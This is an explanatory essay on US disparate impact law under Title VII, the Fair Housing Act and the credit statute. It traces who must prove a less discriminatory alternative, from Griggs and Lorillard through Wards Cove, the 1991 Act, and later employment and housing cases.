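# Less discriminatory alternatives in US disparate impact law: who must prove them, and what that means for algorithmic decision tools

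## How a disparate impact case works

In US antidiscrimination law, disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one protected group more than another, regardless of intent. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a company refuses to hire women. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a short guide for members of Congress, illustrates disparate impact with a stockroom whose owner hires only people at least six feet tall. The rule excludes far more women than men, even if the owner never considered sex.

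That alone does not make the rule illegal. A practice with a disparate impact is legal if it serves a real business need, unless someone can identify a less discriminatory alternative. This is another practice that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller disparity, such as providing a step stool in the stockroom.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

The doctrine comes from an employment case, the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly kept Black workers in Labor, one of the plant's five departments, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. Since 1955 it had also required new hires to have a high school diploma for any department except Labor. When it stopped confining Black workers to Labor, it extended the diploma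 requirement to transfers out of it. The first Black worker to transfer out was a high school graduate who had been in Labor since 1953. He moved in August 1966, five months after workers had filed charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination.

On July 2, 1965, the day the new federal ban on job discrimination took effect, the company added two aptitude tests for new employees seeking work outside the Labor department. A little later it let existing employees without a diploma transfer to the better departments if they passed two tests, the Wonderlic, which is supposed to measure general intelligence, and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of all graduates.

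None of these rules mentioned race, and the lower courts found that the company had applied them to Black and white workers alike. But in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett.

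The court of appeals upheld the rules because it found no discriminatory purpose in them. The Supreme Court reversed, though it accepted that the company might have meant well and noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. It held that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them, and so had outlawed practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation." An employer could keep such a practice only by showing that it was a business necessity.

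Duke Power had adopted both requirements without any serious study of whether they predicted performance. A vice president testified that the company thought they would generally improve the quality of the workforce. White employees without diplomas, hired before the rule, were still doing satisfactory work and winning promotions in the departments the rule now covered. The Court did not consider whether some other test would have served the company better, because the company had failed to justify the ones it used. The Court also added a caution that has caused trouble ever since: Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified people, and a preference for any group, minority or majority, is exactly what the law forbids.

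### The three statutes

*Griggs* was decided under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers hiring, firing, pay and promotion and bars discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental and financing of homes. It protects the same five traits, plus disability and having children in the household. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all types of credit, including mortgages, credit cards and business loans. It protects those five traits, plus marital status, age and income from public assistance. Mortgages fall under both the housing and credit statutes.

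The legal basis for disparate impact claims is stronger in some of the three areas than in others. For employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. For housing, the Supreme Court recognized it in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. For lending, the Congressional Research Service describes the theory as resting on court opinions and agency regulations, and an agency can rewrite its regulations.

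### The three steps

A disparate impact case has three steps. The outline below follows Title VII, which sets them out. Housing and lending cases have followed the same general pattern, with different wording and some disagreement about who must prove what.

The plaintiff must first name a particular practice, such as a test, a diploma rule or a cutoff score, and prove that it causes the disparity between the groups. An unbalanced workforce is not enough. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white workers, but the Supreme Court held that this did not make out a case. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Court feared employers who had to answer for every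 imbalance would see racial quotas as their only practical protection. If the plaintiff cannot tie the disparity to a practice, the case ends without the defendant having to justify anything.

At the second step, the defendant must prove business necessity. Under Title VII, this means showing that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." For a test, the usual evidence is a validity study, which measures how well the test predicts what the employer uses it to predict, such as job performance. The stockroom owner would try to show that workers need to reach the top shelves. A defendant who fails at this step loses, as Duke Power did, and the plaintiff does not have to propose an alternative.

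How much the employer must show is disputed. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, under which employers should validate any selection procedure that has a disparate impact. In a June 2026 opinion for the EEOC, the Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for just one kind of validation study, which correlates test scores with job performance. The Office rejected the Guidelines' approach as unlawful and unconstitutional. In its view, a practice need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job related unless there is reason to think otherwise. If courts agreed, few employers would lose at the second step, and most cases that survived the first would be decided at the third.

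At the third step, the plaintiff can still win by proving a less discriminatory alternative. Applicants to the stockroom would argue that shorter workers could reach the shelves with step stools. Under Title VII, the plaintiff succeeds at this step only if the employer also refuses to adopt the alternative. If the plaintiff fails, the defendant wins and keeps the practice, even though it excludes one group more than another.

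According to the Congressional Research Service, a finding of disparate impact under Title VII does not lead to damages the way a finding of disparate treatment can. The Service also reports a general view that disparate impact cases are hard to prove.

### Measuring the disparity

The basic measure at the first step is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the defendant hires, approves or accepts. Suppose 500 white and 500 Black applicants take a hiring test, and 300 white and 200 Black applicants pass. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives a ratio of 0.67.

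The Uniform Guidelines contain a rule of thumb for interpreting that number, called the four-fifths rule or 80% rule. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact. Four-fifths of 60% is 48%, so to meet the rule, at least 240 Black applicants would have had to pass, 40 more than did.

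A separate question is whether a gap of this size could be luck. Imagine that every applicant, Black or white, really had the same chance of passing. The best estimate of that chance is the overall pass rate, 500 out of 1,000, or 0.5. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly the size of gap that luck alone tends to produce, is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.032.

The actual gap is 0.20, or about 6.3 standard errors. A gap that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in four billion tries. Courts have often treated gaps of more than two or three standard errors as suspicious, a threshold the Supreme Court used in *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 case about grand jury selection.

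The two measures agree in this example, but they can disagree. If only five people from each group took the test, and three white and two Black applicants passed, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the gap would be only 0.6 standard errors and of almost no use to a court as evidence. If there were again 500 in each group, but 250 Black applicants passed instead of 200, the ratio would rise to 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The gap would still be 3.2 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

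The four-fifths rule is a guide, not the legal test. The Congressional Research Service says the EEOC's regulations "generally require" it, which slightly overstates its role in practice. Title VII contains no such number, and the statutory test is whether a practice causes a disparate impact. The Guidelines also allow for small samples and for smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant. A plaintiff can therefore fail the first step with a ratio below 0.8 or pass it with a ratio above 0.8.

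### The two kinds of burden

This arithmetic doesn't show whether the test predicts job performance. Suppose the employer offers a study in which people with higher scores later got better ratings from their supervisors. The applicants' expert answers that the sample was small and the ratings unreliable, and the judge finds both sides equally convincing. The outcome then depends on which side has the burden of proof.

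That depends on which burden the employer carries. A burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point. A burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, which in a civil case usually means showing that the point is more likely true than not. If the employer has only a burden of production, its study meets that burden. The applicants must then persuade the judge that the test is unjustified, and they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the employer has the burden of persuasion, it loses on the same evidence.

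The Supreme Court and Congress have disagreed over who must prove business necessity. In *Wards Cove*, the Court required the employer only to produce evidence of business necessity and left the burden of persuasion with the workers. Congress overrode that part of the decision in 1991.

The same logic applies to the alternative. Say the applicants propose a different test, which they believe would predict performance just as well and pass 55% of white and 48% of Black applicants. They have one small trial in its favor, and the employer has another against it. If the applicants carry the burden of persuasion and the judge is left unsure, the old test stays in place. The employer would lose if it instead had to prove that no such alternative existed. The Office of Legal Counsel would go further in the employer's favor. In its view, a court should not override the employer's own assessment when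 the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is "reasonably debatable."

The burden also matters well before trial. Whoever carries it has to find the evidence and pay for the search, and the most useful evidence about an alternative test (applicants' scores and the later job performance of those hired) is normally in the defendant's files.

### Who enforces the law now

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from disparate impact enforcement. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it national policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination*, 2025). He directed agencies to give such enforcement low priority and ordered a review of pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments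 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025). The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on the Uniform Guidelines in June 2026. In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases entirely (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). On October 28, the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on employers' use of criminal records. By then it had also sent the White House a plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

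The Justice Department's opinion changes neither Title VII nor workers' right to sue under it, as Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines would not end liability either. Employers would still have to defend their tests but would lose an officially approved method of doing so, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Fourteen state attorneys general said in their September 2026 *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that neither a president nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed, and several of them have their own state laws to enforce. In practice, more of the enforcement falls to private plaintiffs, who are at a disadvantage. The EEOC can demand an employer's records while it investigates a charge, but a rejected applicant usually has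 to file a lawsuit before seeing any.

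## Who must prove the alternative in employment cases

In the early 1970s, several federal courts of appeals, the level just below the Supreme Court, made employers sued under Title VII prove that no acceptable alternative existed. A worker could therefore win on this issue without seeing any of the employer's records. The burden of persuasion has since moved to the plaintiff, but Congress did not write that into the statute until 1991, and its wording left some details open.

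### When employers carried the burden

The leading case was *Robinson v. Lorillard Corporation* (1971), which the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit decided a few weeks after *Griggs*. Lorillard made cigarettes in Greensboro, North Carolina. The plaintiffs were Black workers whom it had hired before May 31, 1962, into four departments: blending, cutting, service, and shipping and receiving. The company counted seniority by department, so workers who transferred lost the seniority they had built up. The rule applied to everyone, but it most harmed the workers whom the company had kept out of the better departments.

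Judge Simon Sobeloff wrote the opinion. He had dissented in part when the same court upheld Duke Power's rules, and the Supreme Court had just agreed with him. He set three conditions for business necessity: the business purpose had to be compelling enough to outweigh the racial impact, the practice had to serve that purpose effectively, and there had to be "no acceptable alternative policies or practices" that would serve it better, or equally well with a smaller racial impact. He explained in a footnote that the last condition follows from the word "necessary", since a practice is hardly necessary if a less discriminatory one works as well.

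The employer had to prove the condition because it was part of business necessity. Lorillard lost, and the court held that workers whose pay had suffered under the system should receive compensation.

The Greensboro workers would probably have lost a few years later, because in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) the Supreme Court read Title VII to protect genuine seniority systems even when they prolong the effects of discrimination that predates the Act. But the *Lorillard* test spread well beyond seniority cases. By 1973 the Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits had issued similar decisions. The Sixth Circuit cited these together with *Lorillard* in *EEOC v. Ball Corporation* (1981), where the EEOC was still arguing that an employer had failed to prove business necessity because it had not shown that no alternative was available. The Ninth Circuit used Sobeloff's wording in a challenge to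 a police department's height rule, and again in *Harriss v. Pan American World Airways*, a case about the treatment of pregnant flight attendants.

The EEOC had taken this position before *Lorillard*. Its August 1970 guidelines required an employer whose test screened out a protected group to validate the test and demonstrate that suitable alternatives were unavailable.

An employer in this position has to prove that no better alternative exists, but no employer can rule out every hiring method that anyone might think of. The task was somewhat narrower because the alternative had to be available and, in Sobeloff's word, "acceptable." The argument for the rule is that the employer knows its own jobs, has the performance records and chose the practice. Later courts and legislators have mostly had to decide whether the employer's difficulty is worse than the one a worker faces in proving that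 a better alternative exists.

### A sentence in *Albemarle*

The Albemarle Paper Company required applicants for the better-paid lines of work at its mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, to pass two tests, the Beta and the Wonderlic, one of the tests Duke Power had used. Shortly before trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests. He compared the scores of 105 employees, nearly all of them white, with their supervisors' ratings in ten groups of jobs. Higher scores on one test or the other went with better ratings in only some of the groups.

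In June 1975, the Supreme Court found this study inadequate in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*. The supervisors had rated workers without definite criteria. The study concentrated on jobs near the top of each line of work, although the company used the tests to choose people for jobs near the bottom. It also measured experienced white workers, when many of the applicants were young, inexperienced and Black. Of the eight justices who took part, only Chief Justice Burger dissented, and only in part.

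That was enough to decide the case, but Justice Stewart's opinion also covered what would follow if an employer, unlike this company, proved that its tests were job related. The plaintiff, he wrote, could still show that another way of choosing workers would meet the employer's legitimate needs "without a similarly undesirable racial effect." The third step comes from this sentence, which leaves it to the plaintiff to prove the alternative.

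The sentence was dictum, meaning a remark that was not necessary to the decision. Stewart noted in the same paragraph that the only issue before the Court was whether Albemarle had shown its tests to be job related. Lower courts usually respect the Supreme Court's dicta but are not bound by them as they are by holdings, so a court that preferred Sobeloff's test could keep using it. The sentence also leaves open whether the employer must prove the absence of alternatives as part of business necessity. A court could in principle require the employer to make some showing on alternatives first, and then give the plaintiff a chance to prove one.

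The Court created a different problem when it explained the sentence by saying that proof of an alternative would suggest that the tests were only a "pretext" for discrimination. It took that term from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), a disparate treatment case in which a Black mechanic said that his former employer had refused to rehire him because of his race and his civil rights activities. In disparate treatment cases, the plaintiff must prove the employer's motive, and a pretext is a false reason that hides it.

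An employer's motive is not supposed to matter in a disparate impact case. Suppose an employer uses a test in good faith, and a rejected applicant proves that another test predicts performance just as well and excludes far fewer Black applicants. If alternatives matter only as evidence of motive, as the word "pretext" suggests, an employer that didn't know about the other test should win. *Griggs* supports a different view, that alternatives matter because nobody should lose a job to an unnecessary barrier, which makes the employer's good faith irrelevant. The disagreement persists, and in 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel extended the motive-based view to the whole doctrine, describing disparate impact as a way "to smoke out intentional discrimination."

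### The Uniform Guidelines

In 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice jointly issued the Uniform Guidelines, which replaced the EEOC's 1970 rules. The EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978) took a middle course on alternatives, in a passage now at 29 C.F.R. § 1607.3(B). If two procedures serve the employer's legitimate interest and are "substantially equally valid," the employer should use the one with the smaller adverse impact. An employer that carries out a validity study should therefore look into suitable alternatives as part of it.

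The passage covers both other procedures and other ways of using the same procedure. For example, an employer that ranks applicants by test score and hires from the top should look for a different test. It should also consider whether a pass mark followed by an interview would work as well and exclude fewer people from one group.

An employer that has made a reasonable effort to find alternatives and has validated its test may keep using the test until it is due for review. If someone then brings the employer another procedure, with evidence that it has less adverse impact and substantial evidence that it is valid for the same job in similar circumstances, the employer should investigate that procedure too.

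This is much less demanding than the 1970 rule, which required the employer to show that no suitable alternative was available. It is also different from a burden of persuasion. An employer that looked properly and found nothing has done what the Guidelines recommend, but a plaintiff can still win by proving an alternative that the employer missed. If the employer never looked, its validity study falls short of the Guidelines, which weakens its case at the second step. But a judge can still find the test job related on other evidence, and the plaintiff then has to prove the alternative as usual.

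The Guidelines cannot change the statutory burdens. Under Title VII, the EEOC can make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, as it acknowledges in its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026). Its guidance on what the statute means is advisory but influential. The Supreme Court relied on the 1970 guidelines in *Griggs*, and again in *Albemarle* when it found fault with the psychologist's study.

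The four agencies put the Guidelines into their own regulations, but since the summer of 2026 some have been removing them. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which inherited the Civil Service Commission's role in federal hiring, removed its references to the Guidelines after the Justice Department called them unlawful. The removal took effect on July 31, according to a law firm's summary, NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the department's copy, which applied to federal contractors, on October 26. Neither action changed the EEOC's copy, which matters most to private employers.

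The EEOC plans to remove its copy through two rules. One would rescind the framework for validating tests. The EEOC treats that framework as interpretation and had not invited public comment on rescinding it when it published its plans. The National Law Review reported a target of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the rule to take effect, but warned that such dates often slip. The other rule, which must go through public comment first, would end the duty to keep validation records and records of how selection procedures affect each race and sex. The proposed rescission was at the White House for review in October 2026, Law360 reported.

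Once the rescission takes effect, the EEOC will no longer advise employers to look for alternatives when they validate a test, though plaintiffs can still prove that an alternative exists.

### *Watson* and *Wards Cove*

In the 1980s the Supreme Court addressed the burden of proof directly. One case was brought by Clara Watson, a Black teller at the Fort Worth Bank and Trust in Texas. In 1980 and 1981 she applied for four promotions, and each time the bank chose a white applicant. The bank had about 80 employees and no formal criteria for promotion, so supervisors used their own judgment.

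In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), all eight justices who took part agreed that a plaintiff could challenge this kind of subjective decision-making as a practice with a disparate impact, but they split over how the case should then proceed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of them, worried that employers could not easily validate a supervisor's judgment and would turn to quotas for protection. To prevent that, she would have required the employer only to produce evidence of a business justification, leaving the burden of persuasion on the plaintiff throughout. The plaintiff would also have to show any alternative, and the judge should consider its cost. She thought courts were generally worse than employers at redesigning business practices and should not try.

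Justice Blackmun, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall, answered that once a plaintiff has proved the disparity, the employer must prove business necessity, not just offer evidence of it. He said *Griggs* and *Albemarle* had already settled this. Justice Stevens did not take a side. O'Connor's proposals had only four of eight votes, so they did not bind lower courts.

The Court decided *Wards Cove*, the Alaskan cannery case, by 5 to 4 on June 5, 1989. Justice Kennedy, who had not taken part in *Watson* a year earlier, supplied the fifth vote. The majority adopted O'Connor's allocation of the burden on justification and also lowered the standard. The practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals in a significant way, but it did not have to be essential to the business. Stevens, in dissent, considered the employer's justification a true defense, which the party raising it normally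 has to prove.

The majority left the burden of proving an alternative with the workers. They could still win by offering an equally effective alternative that reduced the disparity, if the cannery companies then refused to adopt it, a condition that was not in *Albemarle*. The Court reasoned that such a refusal would contradict the companies' claim that they were using their current methods for nondiscriminatory reasons.

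The new condition follows from the idea of pretext. If an alternative matters as evidence of the employer's motive, its existence alone shows little. An employer that learns of an equally good alternative and rejects it gives the court some evidence of that motive. Under the *Albemarle* sentence, the plaintiff only had to show that the alternative would work.

Evenly balanced evidence at either the second or the third step favored the worker under *Lorillard* but the employer after *Wards Cove*.

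### The Civil Rights Act of 1991

Congress passed a bill to reverse *Wards Cove* in 1990, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, arguing that it would lead employers to adopt quotas. The Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. The drafting of the Act he signed in November 1991 reflects a compromise. One clause exempted the cannery workers' own case from the new rules.

Under section 2000e-2(k)(1)(A) of title 42 of the US Code, a plaintiff can establish liability in either of two ways.

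Under (1)(A)(i), the plaintiff "demonstrates" that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, and the employer "fails to demonstrate" that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Title VII separately defines "demonstrates" as meeting "the burdens of production and persuasion." With this definition, Congress overrode *Wards Cove* on justification, so an employer that only produces some evidence no longer gets past the second step.

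Under (1)(A)(ii), the plaintiff "makes the demonstration described in subparagraph (C)" about an alternative employment practice, and the employer "refuses to adopt" it. So Congress returned the burden of proving business necessity to the employer but left the burden of proving an alternative with the plaintiff.

Subparagraph (C) is strange because it defines the demonstration only by a date. On the concept of an alternative employment practice, the demonstration must be "in accordance with the law as it existed on June 4, 1989," the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. Congress told the courts to ignore that decision's treatment of alternatives without supplying a new standard.

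The law of June 4, 1989 was not settled. The Supreme Court had repeated the *Albemarle* sentence in later cases, while the *Watson* opinion had only four votes behind it. Some courts of appeals had *Lorillard* as precedent. For the provisions dealing with *Wards Cove*, the Act lets judges consult only one short memorandum as legislative history, so they cannot rely on the debates in Congress. The memorandum has a few lines on business necessity and on when to treat several practices as one, but it mentions alternatives only in its heading.

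A plaintiff could argue that (C) brings *Lorillard* back, because several circuits made employers disprove alternatives before June 1989 and that was therefore the law as it existed. The wording is against this, because (1)(A)(ii) requires the "complaining party" to make the demonstration, and (C) only specifies which "concept" of an alternative courts must apply. That concept covers what counts as an alternative, including whether cost matters, but not who has to prove it. The Supreme Court read the Act this way in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a dispute over a firefighters' promotion exam, where it said the plaintiff has to show the alternative after the employer has met its own burden.

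The Act also contradicts itself slightly. It restores the law on alternatives as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*, but it also requires a plaintiff who relies on an alternative to show that the employer refused to adopt it. The Supreme Court had never required that before *Wards Cove*.

### What counts as a refusal

The statute does not specify when the employer must have refused the alternative, who must have proposed it, or how much the employer must have known about it. The strictest reading would require someone to have proposed the alternative to the employer before it used the disputed practice. The loosest reading would be satisfied if the plaintiff's expert described the alternative in a report during the lawsuit and the employer kept using the disputed practice.

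The Seventh Circuit has leaned toward a strict standard for plaintiffs. In *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2003), Black and Hispanic police officers challenged how the city chose sergeants. They proposed basing more promotions on supervisors' assessments of officers' work and fewer on exam results. The court ruled against them. It read the statute as suggesting that plaintiffs should present a workable alternative and give the employer an opportunity to adopt it.

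The outcome of *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006) depended on timing. In January 1997, a task force recommended that the city promote some sergeants on merit. The city knew of this idea, but the next month it promoted another group using only the results of an earlier exam. Over a dissent, the court held that the officers had not shown that the city had a usable way of judging candidates' merit by February, and an employer cannot refuse an alternative that is not yet available.

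The First Circuit was more receptive in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016), a challenge by Black police officers to a hair test for drugs. The officers argued that the police department could have followed up a positive hair test with a series of urine tests. The court agreed with the city that the hair test was job related, but sent the case back because a jury could find that the follow-up tests were a valid alternative and that the department had refused to adopt them.

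The strict reading gives the employer fair warning, and it fits the word "refuses," since people do not normally refuse what they haven't been offered. But rejected applicants can seldom offer an alternative. They may not know which test they failed, let alone which other tests would predict performance equally well. If they must make a proposal before the employer acts, the third step mainly helps unions, current employees and people who apply more than once.

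Allowing a proposal during the lawsuit solves that problem but makes back pay harder to justify, because an employer that first hears of an alternative in 2026 did not refuse it in 2023, when it turned the plaintiff away. A court could still order the employer to change its practice from now on. The employer might also escape liability altogether by adopting the alternative as soon as the evidence looked bad, which would help future applicants but do little for the plaintiff who paid for the expert.

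A refusal requirement can also discourage employers from studying alternatives before anyone sues. An employer that studies several tests, finds a less discriminatory one and doesn't adopt it has created strong evidence against itself, whereas one that never studies alternatives has none to refuse. The Uniform Guidelines encouraged employers to investigate alternatives, since skipping the investigation could weaken an employer's validity study.

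The grammar doesn't make it entirely clear who must prove the employer's refusal. The plaintiff makes the "demonstration" about the alternative, but the refusal is in a separate clause with no verb of proof. The Office of Legal Counsel reads both as part of the plaintiff's burden, which is probably right because a plaintiff normally has to prove every element of a claim unless the law provides otherwise.

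### Whether alternatives also bear on business necessity

On the simplest reading of the Act, alternatives matter only at the third step. At the second step, the employer must prove that its practice is job related and consistent with business necessity, but does not have to address any other practice. On a second reading, the plaintiff still has the burden at the third step, but alternatives can also count against the employer at the second, because it is hard to call a practice necessary when another already serves the same purpose.

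*EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (8th Cir. 2006) is the best-known support for the second reading. Workers in the sausage department of a Dial canned-meat plant lifted and carried rods of sausages weighing about 35 pounds, and many got hurt. In 2000 Dial began giving applicants a strength test in which they carried a 35-pound bar back and forth between two frames, lifting it onto each. Women's share of new hires fell from 46% in the three years before the test to 15% afterward. Overall, 38% of women and 97% of men passed, a ratio of 0.39.

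Dial mainly justified the test by pointing to a fall in injuries, but that fall began in 1998, two years before the test was introduced. Since late 1996 the company had been rotating workers between jobs, lowering some machines to make lifting easier and carrying out safety audits. There was also evidence that women were hurt no more often than men before the test. The trial judge found that Dial had not proved business necessity.

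On appeal, Dial argued that the judge had wrongly required it to prove that there was no less discriminatory alternative. The Eighth Circuit agreed that the EEOC had the burden of proof on alternatives, but the case had never reached that question because Dial had failed at the second step, proving business necessity. The court explained that an employer must show a need for the practice as part of that step, and Dial had not shown that its other safety measures "could not produce the same results."

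This is close to *Lorillard*, but narrower. Dial had to address only the injury-prevention measures that it was already using and that seemed to be working, not every possible measure. The decision is partly about causation, because any employer that points to an improvement as proof that its test works has to separate the test's effect from the effects of its other changes.

Other decisions have also considered alternatives at the second step. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which ruled out about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. The state argued that guards needed to be strong. The Supreme Court found no evidence tying height and weight to the necessary strength, and said that a state interested in strength could test for it directly. The state lost at the second step, although the Court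 also repeated the sentence from *Albemarle* that requires the plaintiff to prove an alternative.

Cutoff scores raise the same issue. In *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), the Third Circuit considered a rule requiring Philadelphia transit police applicants to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes. About 60% of men and 12% of women passed. The court held that an employer must show that its cutoff measures the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully. A lower cutoff is an obvious alternative, so under *Lanning* the employer has to explain why a lower one would be inadequate. The transit authority later persuaded the courts that its cutoff met this standard, and it kept the rule.

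The case for the simpler reading rests on the Act's structure. If employers had to disprove alternatives to establish business necessity, plaintiffs would hardly ever need (1)(A)(ii), and the refusal requirement would have almost no effect. A plaintiff who could not prove a refusal would raise the same alternative one step earlier, and the employer would have to disprove it. Congress also chose the phrase "consistent with business necessity," which sounds milder than "necessary."

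The Eleventh Circuit applied the simpler reading in *Fitzpatrick v. City of Atlanta* (1993). Atlanta required its firefighters to be clean-shaven so that their breathing masks would seal against the face. The rule fell more heavily on Black men, who more often have a skin condition that makes shaving painful. The firefighters who sued wanted the city to allow very short beards. The court accepted safety as the city's justification and required the firefighters to prove that masks would seal safely over short beards. They had no such proof, so they lost, even though the city had previously allowed these beards.

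The structural argument works well against *Lorillard* in its full form, but it is weaker against *Dial*. An employer can be responsible for proving a real need, including why its existing measures do not meet it, without having to anticipate every alternative a plaintiff might propose. (1)(A)(ii) still matters under that rule because it covers practices the employer has never tried. *Fitzpatrick* is consistent with this, since Atlanta had evidence of a danger that the old practice might not prevent, while Dial had little evidence that its test was preventing anything.

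The plaintiff bears the burden of persuasion on the alternative itself, and a court that puts it on the employer makes a mistake. But evidence of an alternative can also defeat the employer earlier, at the second step, if it casts enough doubt on whether the practice meets a real need. At that step the plaintiff does not have to prove that the employer refused to adopt the alternative, and wins if the judge is left unsure about necessity. This strategy would be less useful if courts accepted the looser standard for necessity that the Justice Department proposed in 2026, because an employer could usually meet that standard without discussing alternatives.

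### Age claims

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, a separate statute that protects workers who are 40 or older, has no third step. It allows employers to act on "reasonable factors other than age." In 1991, Congress added nothing to it about disparate impact or alternatives.

In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), police officers in Jackson, Mississippi, challenged a pay plan that gave proportionately larger raises to officers with less than five years of service. About 66% of officers under 40 received raises of more than 10%, compared with 45% of those over 40. The city wanted to bring its junior salaries up to the level of nearby police forces. The Supreme Court held, 5 to 3, that older workers can bring disparate impact claims, but all eight justices who took part ruled against these officers. The majority acknowledged that there may have been other reasonable ways to raise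 junior pay, but said it was enough that the city's way was reasonable.

The majority wrote that the business necessity test "asks whether there are other ways for the employer to achieve its goals" without a disparate impact, while the reasonableness test does not. This was another dictum, since the case did not involve Title VII. But it treats alternatives as part of business necessity, as *Lorillard* had, and plaintiffs who favor the reading in *Dial* can cite it.

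In an age case, the employer carries the burden of persuasion on whether it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Supreme Court held this in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), in which a laboratory had laid off 31 salaried employees, 30 of them at least 40 years old. An employer that proves its method was reasonable wins, even if a worker can prove that another method would have saved as much money and laid off fewer older people.

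## Who must prove the alternative in housing and lending cases

Congress never wrote burdens of proof for disparate impact into the Fair Housing Act or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the ones it enacted in 1991 apply only to Title VII. In housing cases, the appeals courts made their own rules for more than thirty years and disagreed about who had to prove the alternative. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) addressed the question in a 2013 regulation, which it has since rewritten, restored and proposed to delete. In credit cases, it has never been clear who must prove the alternative, and under the main federal regulation in effect since July 2026, lenders cannot be liable for disparate impact at all.

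### How the appeals courts split

*Resident Advisory Board v. Rizzo* (3d Cir. 1977) was the leading case for putting the burden on the defendant. Philadelphia had cleared a racially mixed site in its Whitman section and planned to build 120 townhouses there for public housing tenants. The surrounding neighborhood was by then almost entirely white. Residents blocked the construction crews, and Frank Rizzo, who became mayor in 1972, opposed the project until it collapsed. About 95% of the people on the city's public housing waiting list were not white.

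The Third Circuit held that once a plaintiff proves a discriminatory effect, the defendant must show that its action serves a legitimate interest, in theory and in practice, and that no alternative would serve that interest with less discriminatory impact. Philadelphia's agencies could not justify abandoning the project, and the court upheld an order to build it.

The rule in *Rizzo* sounds like the one in *Lorillard*, but a footnote in *Rizzo* may reduce the defendant's burden on alternatives to only a burden of production. Under the footnote, if the defendant introduces evidence that no alternative exists, the burden returns to the plaintiff to show that one does.

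The Second Circuit was stricter in *Huntington Branch, NAACP v. Town of Huntington* (1988). Huntington, a mostly white town on Long Island, allowed private developers to build apartments only in its urban renewal area, where about half the residents were minorities. A nonprofit wanted to build 162 subsidized apartments in a part of town that was 98% white, but the town refused to rezone the land. About 24% of Black families in the town needed subsidized housing, compared with 7% of all families.

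The Second Circuit required the town of Huntington to prove that no less discriminatory alternative would serve its interests. Huntington said its zoning rule steered developers toward the run-down renewal area. The court answered that tax incentives could do the same without keeping apartments out of the rest of the town, and it ordered the town to rezone the site. The Supreme Court affirmed later that year in a short unsigned opinion. Because the town had conceded that the disparate impact test applied, the justices didn't decide whether the Second Circuit had the right test.

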